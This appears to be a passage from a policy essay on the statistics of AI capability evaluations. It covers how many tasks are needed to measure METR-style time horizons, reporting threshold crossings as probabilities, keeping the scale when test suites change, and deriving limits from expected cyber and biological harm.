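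The most useful tasks are those close to the limit. At METR's average slope, the success rate falls by about 15 percentage points per doubling of task length near the 50 percent mark. An error of 0.51 doublings in the horizon therefore corresponds to an error of about 7.7 percentage points in the success rate on 16-hour tasks. For that precision, evaluators would need about 42 unrelated tasks of that length with one attempt each, or 31 with six attempts each. A suite of 228 tasks of all lengths may be no more precise if few of them are near the limit. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most in 2025.

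Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, but it would raise the action limit from 9 hours to 12 and let the developer wait about six weeks longer. Four people attempting each of the 126 extra tasks, at 16 hours per attempt, would work about 8,000 hours in total. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $800,000, which is probably much less than six weeks of unnecessary restrictions would cost a leading developer.

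Thresholds that require high reliability take far more tasks to test. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them broken. If broken tasks kept every model's score at or below 98 percent, every model would appear to have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

Evaluators can also stratify the suite, which means fixing the share of each kind of task in advance. Heron, for example, completed 80 percent of tidy tasks and 20 percent of messy ones, and the two kinds were equally common. If evaluators draw *k* tasks at random and give Heron one attempt at each, the variance of its success rate is 0.25/*k*. If they always draw equal numbers of tidy and messy tasks, the variance falls to 0.16/*k*, which random draws would match only with 56 percent more tasks.

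It makes sense to divide a suite by task length and field, but the labels given to tasks can be misleading. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, question writers' difficulty ratings for a set of science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Evaluators also need to report results for each field separately, because an average can hide a dangerous strength in one field.

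Some methods that improve comparisons between AI systems would make estimates of their absolute capability levels worse. In a small pilot, Anand kept only the questions that best separated AI systems, which increased the variance between systems roughly a hundredfold. This helps rank systems, but it removes questions that nearly every system passes or fails, so those that remain no longer represent the original population of questions.

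Official bodies have begun working on suite design. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 31, 2026, on draft voluntary practices for automated tests. In July the agency announced a testing program that keeps its tasks secret from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute tasks, which should bring in work that a single team would overlook. However, these tasks will be drawn from what people offer, and dangerous work may be poorly represented.

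### Reporting a probability

The two teams that tested Heron measured 30 and 45 hours against a threshold of 40. If they reported only whether Heron had crossed the threshold, the first team would say no and the second would say yes. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.51 doublings, the first team should instead report a 21 percent chance that Heron has crossed, and the second a 63 percent chance. These probabilities are much easier to reconcile. If both suites are random samples of the same population, their combined estimate is about 37 hours, with a 37 percent chance that Heron has crossed. A committee that acts on any probability above 5 percent would apply the safeguards after seeing either team's result.

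Probabilities also let researchers combine different kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities such as an attacker's skill, the help a model gives, and the strength of the target's defenses. New evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others. In their case study on phishing, they break the risk into parts that researchers could measure separately. Experts who disagree about the risk could use the network to find which probability they disagree about. The network would still depend on expert guesses wherever data are missing.

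The EU code already lets developers give probability distributions when they forecast when a model will pass the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. Developers' judgments about whether a model has already crossed a threshold are usually less precise, such as a statement that the model does not seem close. Exact probabilities would let outsiders check a developer's record. If a developer gave each of several models a 5 percent chance of having crossed a threshold, and later evidence showed that half of them had, the developer would need wider margins.

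### Keeping the scale when the tasks change

Evaluators have to replace test suites when they saturate, and a 16-hour limit on the old suite may correspond to a different number on the new one. If both suites agree on models with a one-hour horizon, but the new suite stretches the scale above that by 10 percent, the four doublings between one hour and 16 hours become 4.4, and the equivalent limit is about 21 hours. A developer that kept the 16-hour limit would act more than a month early. If the new suite compressed the scale by 10 percent instead, the equivalent limit would be about 12 hours, and a developer that kept the old limit would act too late. METR's last change of suite stretched the scale by about a fifth, which would turn 16 hours into 28.

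Evaluators can translate the limit by testing the same models on both suites and keeping some of the old tasks in the new one. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent change in scale would take 23 to 31 models tested on both suites. The higher figure is for METR's suites, but METR's comparison had only seven models. The estimate assumes that future models will be as spread out, and their results as noisy, as those in the existing data.

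Evaluators would need fewer models if they chose them from the two ends of the range, where a slope is easiest to measure. If the existing models are spread evenly, putting half at each end would triple the sum that determines the slope's precision, and about a dozen models would be enough instead of 31. But evaluators would still need some in the middle to detect a bend, such as the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes.

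Companies retire old models, which makes later comparisons harder. Costa therefore suggests repeatedly testing a fixed panel of models whose weights anyone can download. Costa's records include 35 such models, but none had a METR time horizon. These models also tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, so a panel would need some closed models to cover the top of the scale.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, already does some of this. According to Costa, the center's May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro placed models on a common scale using item response theory, the method behind the Epoch index. The evaluation also kept the agent software and computing budgets fixed and used held-out tasks. These controls make it less likely that a change in the testing setup will be mistaken for a change in the model.

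### Connecting scores to harm

A precise, well-linked score still doesn't say where the limit belongs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose deriving it from expected harm. For each kind of cyberattack, they calculate

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI, add up the results, and adjust for how many people can use the model. The same model could therefore be below the limit if only vetted users had access and above it if anyone could download its weights.

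Capability tests help estimate an attack's chance of success. An attacker has to succeed at every one of several stages, so the probabilities multiply. If an attack has four stages with a 50 percent chance each, it succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If a model raises each chance to 60 percent, it succeeds about 13 percent of the time. This modest gain in capability doubles the harm, and a measurement error of the same size at each stage would double the estimate.

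The harm figures are even less certain than the capability scores. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion for annual cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. An extra $1 billion, the amount Californian law uses to define a catastrophe from a single incident, would add 0.2 percent to the central estimate, too small a change to detect in annual totals. Anterola and colleagues present their inputs as illustrations, and their proposal is most useful for showing which assumptions determine a threshold.

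For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a number. Uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without the model, could supply some of that evidence. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 10 to 20 percent. The EU code lists uplift studies as an example of a suitable test, and METR wrote in January that it planned to use randomized trials alongside benchmarks.

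Incident data can show whether the predictions were right for common harms such as fraud. Developers that sign the EU code commit to monitoring their models after release. The code's suggested methods include collecting incident reports and checking known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the models. In March 2026, NIST listed a report on the challenges of such monitoring, and in August NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. If models with a measured horizon of nine hours were involved in many serious attacks, developers would know that the 16-hour limit was too high. Developers can't wait for such evidence about a pandemic, because the threshold is meant to prevent one.
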